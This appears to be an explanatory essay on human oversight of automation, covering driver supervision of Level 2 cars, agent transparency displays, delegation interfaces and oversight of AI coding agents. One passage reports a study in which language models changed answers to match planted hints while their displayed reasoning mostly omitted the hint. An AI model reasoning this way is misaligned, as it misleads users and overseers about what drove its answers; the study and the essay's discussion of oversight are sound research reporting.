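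Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in a paper first published in 2019. They doubted that results from simplified laboratory tasks would apply to complex workplaces, and tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. More automation did not produce the predicted pattern of better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed. Professional operators know their plant well, work in crews and have other sources of information, so they may be able to keep track of events even when a computer does more of the work.

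Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen unsuitable automation, had not measured routine performance, and had used the wrong method to assess the operators' understanding of the situation. They added that the experiment may have had too few participants to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings showed some of the predicted pattern.

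The objection about routine performance is serious, because an experiment has to measure both sides of a trade-off to detect it. The reply shows that this experiment was weak evidence against the trade-off, but not that the trade-off exists in control rooms. Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, so large experiments tend to use simple tasks and realistic experiments tend to be small. The trade-off therefore has good support in the laboratory but remains uncertain for expert crews.

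Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that researchers also define failure too narrowly. In many experiments, the automation stops or gives a wrong answer. In accidents, automation often works as designed, but it has bad data or the crew misunderstands what it is doing. The performance loss measured in those experiments may not match the loss in such accidents.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

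Many modern cars can stay in their lane and keep a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must supervise and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Unlike control room operators, most drivers have had no special training, and they may have only a second or two to respond.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The automation did not deal with the object, so the driver had to brake or steer.

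The researchers reminded some drivers to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel, and those drivers did so. They also explicitly told some drivers what the car could not do and what the driver was responsible for. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

A later analysis of the same 76 drivers showed that those who crashed had generally reacted later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. All the drivers who crashed had high trust in the car, but so did many who avoided the object.

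The garbage bag makes the share of drivers who crashed harder to interpret, since a driver might decide that hitting a bag is safer than swerving. The stationary car also surprised drivers sooner than the bag did, perhaps because it was larger. And people on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road, but it does show that a driver who is watching the road may still not act.

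### Not looking, not understanding, and waiting for the car

A driver who fails to respond to a hazard may not have looked at it, may have looked without understanding what was happening, or may have understood but waited for the car to act. All three can lead to the same collision, but each needs a different remedy.

Reminders can help people who do not look. *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021) found that drivers with high trust in an automated car spent more time watching videos than those with low trust. Drivers with low trust looked more often at the areas that mattered for driving, but also reported a higher workload. Supervision is tiring. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people watching for hazards that the automation might miss detected fewer as time went on and reported considerable stress. Laziness alone therefore probably does not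 explain why drivers stop looking.

Looking at the road again does not immediately restore a driver's understanding of it. Louw and colleagues (2016) tested 75 drivers supervising automation in a simulator. They drew the drivers' attention away from driving by hiding the road behind light or heavy fog, adding a visual task, or giving them a memory task. These distractions affected where drivers first looked when they had to attend to a developing event, but the differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. However, the drivers who crashed in the first critical event moved their eyes erratically. They may have been searching for an explanation of what they saw, though the eye movements alone cannot confirm this.

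Drivers may also see a hazard but respond clumsily. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Drivers using automatic steering looked further ahead than those steering for themselves, but were less stable once they took over. In ordinary driving, gaze continually guides the hands. Automatic steering interrupts this link, so drivers can be less ready to steer even when they have a better view of the road.

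Victor and colleagues think drivers' expectations best explain the crashes in their study. They argue that supervising a car depends mainly on understanding the need to act, rather than on looking at a threat or holding the wheel. Drivers had been told about the car's limits, but it had handled everything for half an hour, which gave them good reason to think it would handle the next thing too. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because an aid has not flagged it, or follow the aid's wrong advice.

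In 2018, Victor, Johan Engström and others applied predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, to driving. Their work could explain why the drivers reacted late. On this account, people continually predict what they will see next and respond when they see something different. An object grows in a driver's field of view as she approaches it, and if she is driving the car herself, she soon realizes that she must brake. But if she expects the car to brake, she also expects the object to grow at first, so the error becomes obvious only when the car fails to slow down.

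A short delay of this kind can be enough to cause a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop:

*20² / (2 × 8) = 25*

The driver must therefore start braking within 35 metres, which the car covers in 1.75 seconds. If she needs one second to recognise the obstacle and move her foot, she has 0.75 seconds to spare. If she also waits one second to see whether the car will brake, she hits the obstacle.

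The theory fits the late reactions and the role of trust, but slow recognition fits them too. A driver who has relaxed might take longer to realise that the object is stationary, whatever she expects the car to do. Drivers coped better with the same event when an automated car asked them to take over beforehand. But the request alerts the driver and gives her more time, as well as telling her that the car will not act, so this result does not show which explanation is right. To test that, researchers would need to vary what drivers believe the car will do while keeping their alertness and warning time the same.

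Real cars have limits like the one on the test track. In January 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) widened its investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, after fatal collisions with stationary vehicles. It reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, because it could make false detections at long distances. But a driver who has felt the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times would probably infer that it slows for anything in front, much as a pilot might infer too simple a rule for aborting a takeoff.

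The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (2023) reports that investigators of earlier crashes with Level 2 systems pointed to overreliance and to drivers' misunderstanding of what the systems could do. The investigators treated such misuse as foreseeable, which makes the manufacturer partly responsible. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) argues that people nevertheless blame drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided after a long period of supervising the automation.

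Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver at all, or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting and the driver must lead. The second is difficult when the car seldom needs help. Designers could leave some of the steering to the driver, which gives her something to do throughout the trip but takes away some of the convenience she bought the car for.

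## Does showing what the machine intends make it predictable?

A driver who waits a second to find out whether her car will brake could act sooner if the dashboard showed what the car was about to do. Designers can display four kinds of information about a machine. As the car approaches a stopped vehicle, the dashboard might show:

- its present state: "automatic steering and speed control on"
- its reasons: "holding speed because the lane is clear"
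- its next action: "keeping to 72 km/h"
- its uncertainty: "may not detect stopped vehicles"

A machine can correctly display its next action even when it has misread the situation. Suppose the car has failed to detect the stopped vehicle. The state it displays looks normal, and the reason it gives is wrong. Its software registers no unusual uncertainty about this stretch of road, so it can give only a general warning. But the message "keeping to 72 km/h" is accurate, and a driver who can see the stopped vehicle knows from it that she must brake.

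### Three levels of transparency

The US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts this information into three levels. It adapts them from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next.

| Level | What the operator learns | Examples |
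|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to do | State, goals, proposed actions |
| 2 | Why | Reasoning, constraints it has considered |
| 3 | What is likely to result | Predicted outcome, chance of success, uncertainty |

An agent's next action therefore belongs to level 1, and the consequences of that action belong to level 3. Level 3 also combines predictions with the uncertainty about them, which makes some of the later experiments hard to interpret.

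In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues did not require the levels of a display to do the same. An operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They thought an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less, so they did not expect transparency always to increase trust. They expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, because there is more to read.

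### An agent that was wrong three times in eight

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with college students who directed unmanned vehicles on simulated military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked information that participants received in messages, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report.

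Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. The third added uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection, from which the overall share of correct choices follows:

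| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong | Correct choices overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic plans | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, and people with the basic display did only slightly better. Showing reasons helped people both accept good plans and reject bad ones, whereas mere suspicion would have led them to reject more good plans too. Showing uncertainty helped mainly with the bad plans, and its effect on accepting good ones was not statistically significant. Neither response time nor workload increased with transparency.

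The agent's reasons were useful because participants could compare them with information the agent did not have. For instance, if the agent chose a boat for its speed, but a message had just reported that the commander wanted to avoid being noticed, the participant could see what the agent had not considered.

The experiment was favourable to transparency in other ways. The supporting information on the display was always accurate. Participants who rejected the recommended plan could choose the only alternative instead of having to devise a better one. The agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave them a strong reason to keep checking it, unlike automation that rarely fails. Participants also had to judge a plan already in front of them rather than predict what a machine would do.

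A replication by Stowers and colleagues separated predictions from uncertainty. Participants again performed best when the display contained everything, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to decide. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface of this kind, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable even as performance improved.

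### Can people predict a robot from its display?

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Selkowitz and colleagues asked people directly what a machine would do. Participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four displays. The first showed the robot's state and goal, the second added its main reason for acting, the third added its predictions, including how much of its resources it expected to use, and the fourth added its uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, the researchers paused the simulation and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would result.

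People predicted the robot's future state better when the display included the robot's own predictions than when it showed only its state, or its state and the reason for its actions. Adding the reason alone made no significant difference, and also showing the robot's uncertainty did not improve people's predictions further.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because the display contained much of the answer. A participant who had just seen an icon for high fuel use could repeat it without understanding the robot any better. Bhaskara notes that none of the five studies in her review tested whether transparency improved the operator's mental model. Researchers could test whether people had learned from the display by removing it after practice and asking them to predict the robot's behaviour. If they couldn't, the display would still be useful, but they would be unable to predict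 the robot's behaviour when the display was missing or wrong.

### More detail can undo the benefit

Wright and colleagues found that when an agent gave a reason for its recommendation, adding one more detail could cancel the benefit of the reason. Their participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The simplest message contained only the recommendation. A second version added a reason, such as dense fog, and a third also included the age of that information, such as one hour.

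Participants who saw the agent's reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Those who also saw the age of the report did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. An hour-old report of fog is ambiguous because the fog may have cleared, and participants had no way to find out. They performed best when the agent gave its reason without the report's age, but they also trusted it least then. In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes from the start. The agent's reasons then gave no clear overall benefit, and they seemed to hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

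Wright and colleagues found a similar pattern with predictions in an earlier experiment. Participants who chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot used less fuel when the display gave the agent's reasons. When the display also showed how each route would affect the remaining resources, they used more fuel than with reasons alone, though still less than with the basic display. Battery use did not differ.

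Bhaskara concluded that showing an agent's reasons tended to improve performance, but that the most detailed display was not always the best. A larger 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found a generally positive trend across 17 experiments. Transparency seemed to improve performance and situation awareness without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Neither review calculated an average effect, which would be hard to interpret because "high transparency" meant showing predictions in some experiments, uncertainty in others, and the age of a fog report in Wright's.

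Transparency can also have drawbacks. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but they took longer and reported more workload. These drawbacks may have been absent from Mercado's experiment partly because people chose between two plans for one mission at a time. An operator making several such choices at once would have less attention to spare for the reasons behind each plan.

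### Confidence that changes from case to case

A display of uncertainty is most useful when the machine's reliability varies between cases. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in half the cases and 65% in the other half. A pilot working alone is right 75% of the time in both. If she knows only the overall figure, she should always follow the aid, and will be right 80% of the time. If she can tell the two kinds of case apart, she can follow the aid in the first and use her own judgement in the second:

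*(95% + 75%) / 2 = 85%*

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this idea with a neural-network aid designed to help pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half had a display that continually updated the aid's confidence in its own advice.

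Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing matters because wing and tail stalls can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who persists with the wrong advice makes the situation worse.

The participants were experienced pilots who had to act on the advice in a simulated flight, so this is stronger evidence for practical use than a student's choice between two plans. But it supports only displays whose confidence is well founded. If the display in the example above reversed the two kinds of case, the pilot would follow the aid when it was right 65% of the time and ignore it when it was right 95% of the time. She would be right in only 70% of cases, fewer than if she had no aid.

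### Replacing the name of a mode with its effect

Cockpit displays usually name the active mode, but the pilot has to remember what it does, which is difficult on some aircraft. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports a NASA study that found 289 rules for changes between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them, and similar labels could stand for very different flight paths.

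Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposed an "interpreter" display that shows in simple graphical form what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. The pilot would not have to recall the right rule to translate a label into a flight path.

As soon as the captain in Palmer's altitude example turned the vertical speed wheel, such a display could have switched from a path that levelled off at 5,000 feet to one that kept climbing. He still had roughly 900 feet to climb, which takes about 13 seconds at 4,000 feet per minute. That is enough time to correct the mistake, if he looked at the display. The word "ALT" did disappear from the existing display, but that did not show him where the aircraft was going. To prevent the mistake, a display would have to show the effect of turning the wheel before he turned it.

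Mumaw presented the display's design principles and some initial evaluation, so it is too early to conclude that airline crews would have fewer surprises. The general approach has better support. He reports that a handful of earlier redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Yet he says the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces, which he attributes to cost. A new interface may need extra training and more certification work, and it may prevent pilots from flying old and new versions of an aircraft on one qualification. He therefore designed the interpreter as an addition to existing cockpits.

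Drivers have much less time than the captain did. In the earlier braking example, the driver had 0.75 seconds to spare after the obstacle appeared, and she could easily use that up by looking down and reading a message. The car would have to warn her sooner, for instance when it reaches the speed above which it does not respond to stationary objects. But on a motorway that warning might stay on for the whole trip, and she would probably stop noticing it. A display of the next action, placed in her view of the road ahead, would be easier to use, but she would still have to notice that "keeping to 72 km/h" was the wrong thing to do.

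### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Explanations don't reliably help people reject bad advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues gave people an AI system that was about as accurate as they were at judging whether reviews were positive or negative and at answering law school admission test questions. People working with the system did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not increase this advantage, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

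This seems to conflict with Mercado's result, where reasons helped people reject wrong plans. The results may differ because Mercado's participants had messages that the agent had not taken into account, so they could tell from its reasons where to look for a mistake. In the 2021 experiments, the person and the AI system read the same review or question. Highlighting a few words from a review gave the person an argument for the answer but no new evidence to test it against. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally in 2023 that explanations help with decisions to the extent that they let people verify the advice.

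On that view, "the lane is clear" is a useful reason for a driver who is watching the road, because she can check it, but it only reassures a passenger who is reading a book.

### Plans and reasoning from AI agents

AI agents built on language models can write out a plan before they act, and many can show their reasoning in ordinary sentences. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested such plans in a 2025 experiment with 248 people. An agent listed the steps for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, then carried them out in a simulation. The agent worked well when its plan was good and people were suitably involved in carrying it out. But people too readily trusted plans that only looked plausible.

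A plausible plan is hard to check because the mistake may be in something it leaves out. "Run the tests, find the fault and correct it" is a sensible plan for a coding agent, but the programmer with the ".gitignore" file cannot tell from it whether the agent will open the file that contains her passwords. The plan may let her predict the general course of the work quite well and still omit the one action she would have stopped.

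Displayed reasoning also may not describe what determined the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. A user who read an explanation that left out the hint would have had no reason to expect a different answer when the hint changed. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

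An agent's actions are easier to display accurately than its intentions. Conventional software around the agent can intercept its request to open a file or send a message and show the request to the user before carrying it out. Because the display is based on the request, it doesn't depend on the agent describing its intentions correctly.

However, a long job may involve hundreds of such requests. If the user has to read every one, she is back in the monitoring role that Bainbridge thought people could not perform. The software can reduce the work by showing only requests near a limit that matters to her, such as opening a file on the ".gitignore" list or sending data outside the company. She would then see "open the password file" before the file was opened, without searching through hundreds of harmless steps. But someone has to choose those limits in advance, and the software will not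 show requests that are dangerous in ways nobody thought to include.

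## What makes automation directable, and does it help?

The warning "open the password file" is useful to the programmer only if she can do something about it. She could stop the agent altogether, refuse this one request and let the job continue, or tell the agent to finish the task without the file. These choices differ in how much of the agent's useful work she keeps and in how much she has to know. The same range of controls could apply to a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards:

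| Way of directing | Example | What it demands of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it off | Press the red button | Notice the problem and deliver the medicine another way |
| Setting limits in advance | "Never enter the isolation ward" | Foresee what could go wrong |
| Assigning a goal | "Get these to Ward 6 by noon" | Know what the robot can manage by itself |
| Editing its plan | "Go to Ward 6 first, by the east lift" | Read and understand the plan before it starts |
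| Correcting it while it acts | "Wait until that bed has passed" | Watch the robot and know what it is doing |

Setting a limit takes effort only once, and the limit then works without anyone watching, whereas a correction requires someone to be there to make it but can deal with situations nobody foresaw.

### Why an off switch is not enough

An off switch prevents harm only if the operator notices the problem, understands that she must act, and acts in time. Suppose she succeeds at each step in 80% of the cases that get that far. She will then stop the machine in time in only about half of all cases:

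*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%*

Each step can fail. Drivers on the test track looked straight at an obstacle and did not brake. Most of the pilots who descended in the wrong mode were worried by the steep descent but did not recognise its cause.

An operator who switches a machine off must still do the rest of the job. The crew in the second 737 MAX crash cut the power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, but then could not move the tail by hand. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) warned that when machines may act until a supervisor overrides them, the override may come too late or may itself make the system unstable.

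### Calling a play

In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed that people should delegate to machines much as they delegate to human subordinates. This requires a shared model of the work that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so that the supervisor can hand over a whole mission or a single step. They took the idea of a playbook from team sports, where a coach calls a named play and the players, who know roughly what it involves, work out the details.

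Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator chooses a play called "Airfield Denial", which the software requires to include an approach, an attack and a departure. She must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can then press "Finish Plan" to have the software complete the details, or specify more herself, such as that the aircraft approach in formation. A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If she picks a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that it cannot find a workable plan.

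Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which the hospital robot can illustrate:

- A goal states the result: the medicines are on Ward 6.
- A plan states the actions: take the east lift, then turn left.
- A prohibition rules something out: stay away from the isolation ward.
- A stipulation requires something: stop at the nurses' station on the way.
- A policy says how good or bad various outcomes are: a late delivery is bad, but blocking a corridor is worse.

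The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something goes wrong. If the east lift breaks down, a robot with a goal can look for another way up, while a robot with a plan has to report that it can't continue. The plan makes the robot easier to predict, but the goal makes it less dependent on the supervisor anticipating every problem. A policy covers situations that the supervisor can't list in advance, but its effects are harder to foresee because the robot weighs several values at once. The aircraft prototype accepted only plans and stipulations.

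Naming the plays should make the automation more predictable as well as more directable, since anyone who knows "Airfield Denial" has a fair idea of what the aircraft will do. But play names are rather like the names of autopilot modes, and if a playbook grows to dozens of plays with exceptions, operators may be no better at remembering what each play does than pilots are at remembering what each mode does.

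### One supervisor and eight robots

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game called RoboFlag, trying to capture the flag of an opponent who had the same number of robots. They could call automated plays, steer robots by setting points for them to travel to, or do both.

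In the first experiment, participants won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface when they couldn't tell whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, they did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. Plays suit familiar situations, but manual control remains useful for whatever the plays don't cover.

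The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some let participants give instructions at different levels of detail and to one robot or several, while others restricted these choices. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

A likely reason is that choosing how to direct each robot takes time. In an invented example, a flexible interface takes 10 seconds of the operator's time per robot per minute, and a restricted one takes 6. With four robots, the flexible interface takes 40 seconds of each minute. With eight, it would need 80 seconds, which is impossible, while the restricted interface would need 48. A control that improves each robot's behaviour can therefore still hurt the team.

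RoboFlag is a game, and its results may not carry over to longer and more complicated work. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a contractor writing for the US military, noted that few experiments had yet studied people supervising uncrewed vehicles, particularly with help from automation.

### Who should change the machine's role?

A machine's share of the work can also change during a job. Adaptive automation changes its own role, for example by taking over a task when it detects that the operator is overloaded. With adaptable automation, the operator decides when its role changes. A playbook is adaptable because the supervisor chooses what to delegate.

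Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off among the operator's workload, the machine's unpredictability, and the competence of the whole system. If the hospital robot asks a nurse before every change of route, it adds to her workload. If it chooses new routes by itself, she won't always know where it is. If it keeps to one corridor, it is predictable and needs little attention, but it is useless when a bed blocks the way. A better interface can ease the trade-off by making each instruction quicker to give, but someone still has to decide what the robot does when its route is blocked.

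On this view, adaptive automation saves effort but makes the system less predictable. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that operators might not be able to predict a system that changed its own role. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, took the warning seriously but reported evidence in favour of adaptive systems.

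In a 1997 experiment, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a computer aid that recommended descent paths. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated that the controllers' workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. Controllers could understand the rule for when the aid came on, so this was a fairly gentle test of unpredictability.

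A later experiment used a less obvious trigger for automation. Participants identified targets from a drone, rerouted a ground robot around obstacles, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. Some did all of this by hand. Others got automatic target identification partway through the mission, regardless of their performance. In the adaptive condition, the computer took over target identification only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes.

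Fixed and adaptive automation both reduced workload and helped people notice more changes, and adaptive automation helped them notice the most. Unpredictability evidently did not cancel the benefit in this experiment. But the computer took over just one task, and participants who did not expect the takeover could easily see that it had happened. A robot that suddenly changed its route would be a harder test. No group could switch on the automation themselves, so the experiment compares adaptive automation with fixed automation and manual work, but not with adaptable automation.

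Some of the more direct evidence comes from computer menus. The toolbar that Gajos and colleagues tested changed its own buttons, but users could not choose them. In another laboratory comparison, 27 people used menus whose top four items stayed fixed, changed automatically with use (adaptive), or were chosen by the user (adaptable). The fixed menu was faster than the adaptive one, and so was the adaptable menu under some conditions. Most people preferred the adaptable menu. This favours giving people the choice, but moving a menu item takes far less attention than reassigning a robot under fire.

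Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested compromises for military systems. The computer could ask permission before taking over a task, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. They would let it act without permission only in some emergencies, to protect the crew. They also noted that adaptive systems that respond to an operator's performance may help only after the difficult part is over, because measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes.

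### Designing for what each party needs

"Coactive Design" argues that designers focused too much on what a machine could do without people and too little on what people and machines needed from each other.

An experiment they published in 2012 supported this concern. It used a simulation called Blocks World for Teams, in which a person and a software agent collect coloured blocks from different rooms and deliver them in a set order. The researchers varied how much the agent decided for itself, from following single commands to doing its share of the work unprompted. Greater autonomy gave people less to do but made the agent harder to follow, and the team did not keep improving as autonomy increased. The agent did its own tasks well, but coordinating with it was difficult, since a person who doesn't know which block the agent is fetching may fetch the same one.

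Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a design method. The designer breaks a job into tasks and lists the abilities each task needs, such as seeing an object or deciding where to step. For each ability, the designer rates how well one party can manage alone and whether the other could help. Help may be essential, as when a load is too heavy for the robot, or optional, making the work faster or more reliable. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the ratings.

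One row of the resulting table concerns a mobile robot that Terrence Fong had developed in 2001:

| Ability needed | Robot, doing the task | Person, in support |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an obstacle is passable | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Can make the judgement more reliable |

Suppose the designer decides that the person should help with this judgement. Three requirements follow:

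- Observability: the person can't judge an obstacle she can't see, so the robot must show it to her.
- Directability: her answer must be able to change what the robot does.
- Predictability: she must be able to count on the robot to ask before it goes ahead, or she would have to watch it all the time.

Fong's robot met these requirements by sending a picture of an obstacle and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. This keeps the robot from getting stuck when the person is busy, but they need to know how long they have to answer.

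Johnson and colleagues' method calls for only enough information and control to support the kinds of help the designer has chosen, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. In this row, the person needs a picture of the obstacle but probably not the speed of every wheel.

### Picking up a hose by remote control

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap and turn the tap on. DARPA also limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots.

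The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed because the robot could not detect whether it had a good grip. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement before the robot made it. The operator could foresee a bad movement but not correct it, so a failure still meant giving up and recording a new sequence. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

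In the five hose runs, the team used about 50 of these recorded sequences. Half ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused them nine times per run to check on the robot, and corrected seven actions. Eight sequences still failed, but the team recovered from every failure.

The operator also needed a way to correct the robot's picture of the world. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose over the camera image. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one. This made the error observable, and the operator could direct the robot to correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

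The operator moved the robot's arms by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the robot could not reach the position. This method accounted for 99% of arm commands in the hose runs. The other 1% controlled individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five runs without these commands. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed individual joint control.

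The team won with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of the runner-up's 39. Despite the pauses and corrections, it had the third-best speed score among the nine teams in the published results. It also used only slightly more of its data allowance than the teams that used the least.

The result shows that close human direction can work very well in a difficult task, but it does not show how much of the victory came from that direction. The teams also differed in their walking software, programmers and practice. The winning team's robot tied with one other for the fewest falls in the table, at 12, so good walking may account for part of the lead. A controlled test would give the same operators the same robot and remove their ability to correct it in half of the runs.

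### Are levels of automation a useful design tool?

Many designers begin by choosing a level on a scale, such as the ten-level one from manual control to full automation. Moving a task from a person to a machine creates new work, such as checking on the machine, but Sidney Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that such scales encourage designers to think the rest of the work will stay the same. In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and two colleagues listed the usefulness of levels as one of the "seven deadly myths" about autonomous systems.

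In an earlier paper on Coactive Design, Johnson and colleagues raised several objections to rating autonomy on a single scale. "Autonomy" can mean that a machine is able to do something without help, or that it is free to do it without permission. A robot may have the ability but not the permission, or the reverse, and a single number hides the difference. A machine's autonomy can also vary from task to task. Some scales use the percentage of the work in which people intervene, which is hard to define except at the extremes.

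David Kaber and Mica Endsley have defended the use of levels of automation. In their 2004 experiments, which Johnson (2025) cites, intermediate levels helped operators keep track of the situation. Endsley argued in 2018 that the level of automation remains a key part of design. Designers do have to decide how much a machine may do without approval, and research on automation failures would be hard to summarise without some way of ranking how much the automation does.

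Miller's 2005 paper suggests keeping levels but avoiding some of these problems by assigning authority separately to each part of a mission. In his example, a drone might need approval for its takeoff plan, have full authority over its route to the target, and only recommend how to take the photograph. He also distinguishes how broad a task the machine receives from which resources it may use. *Designing by Degree* adapts an eight-level NASA scale for an uncrewed naval vessel. The experts consulted for the paper similarly judged that a design with different levels at different stages matched real operations better than one with the same kind of delegation throughout.

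The critics are right that a level alone is not enough to design a system. "The robot must get approval" specifies who decides, but not whether the person can see the obstacle. Still, the people building a system need to agree on who decides, and they can do so by assigning levels to individual tasks. They can then use the interdependence table to specify what the levels leave out.

### Directing AI agents

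AI agents built on language models offer most of the same controls. A programmer can usually ask a coding agent for a plan, edit it, set permissions, approve individual actions and interrupt the work. Kevin Feng and colleagues built Cocoa, a system in which a researcher and an agent plan a project in a shared document and divide the steps. In a lab study with 16 researchers, Cocoa made the agent easier to steer than a strong chat interface did, and it was no harder to use. Easier steering is a benefit in itself, but it doesn't show that the resulting research was better.

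In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested a similar system, Magentic-UI, on 162 difficult questions that required tools such as a web browser. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% when it could consult a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model with extra information about each task, so the experiment shows how much good advice can help. A real person may know less or be unavailable when the agent asks.

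In February 2026, Anthropic reported usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in.

This could mean that experienced users had learned when the agent needed correction. But people who have stopped approving actions can prevent one only by interrupting, and experienced users may also set harder tasks. The data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Like Fong's robot, an agent that asks at the right point saves the person from having to watch for that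 point.

Approval rates are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and described approval fatigue as a problem. Yet careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. To distinguish careful users from fatigued ones, researchers would need to include some requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

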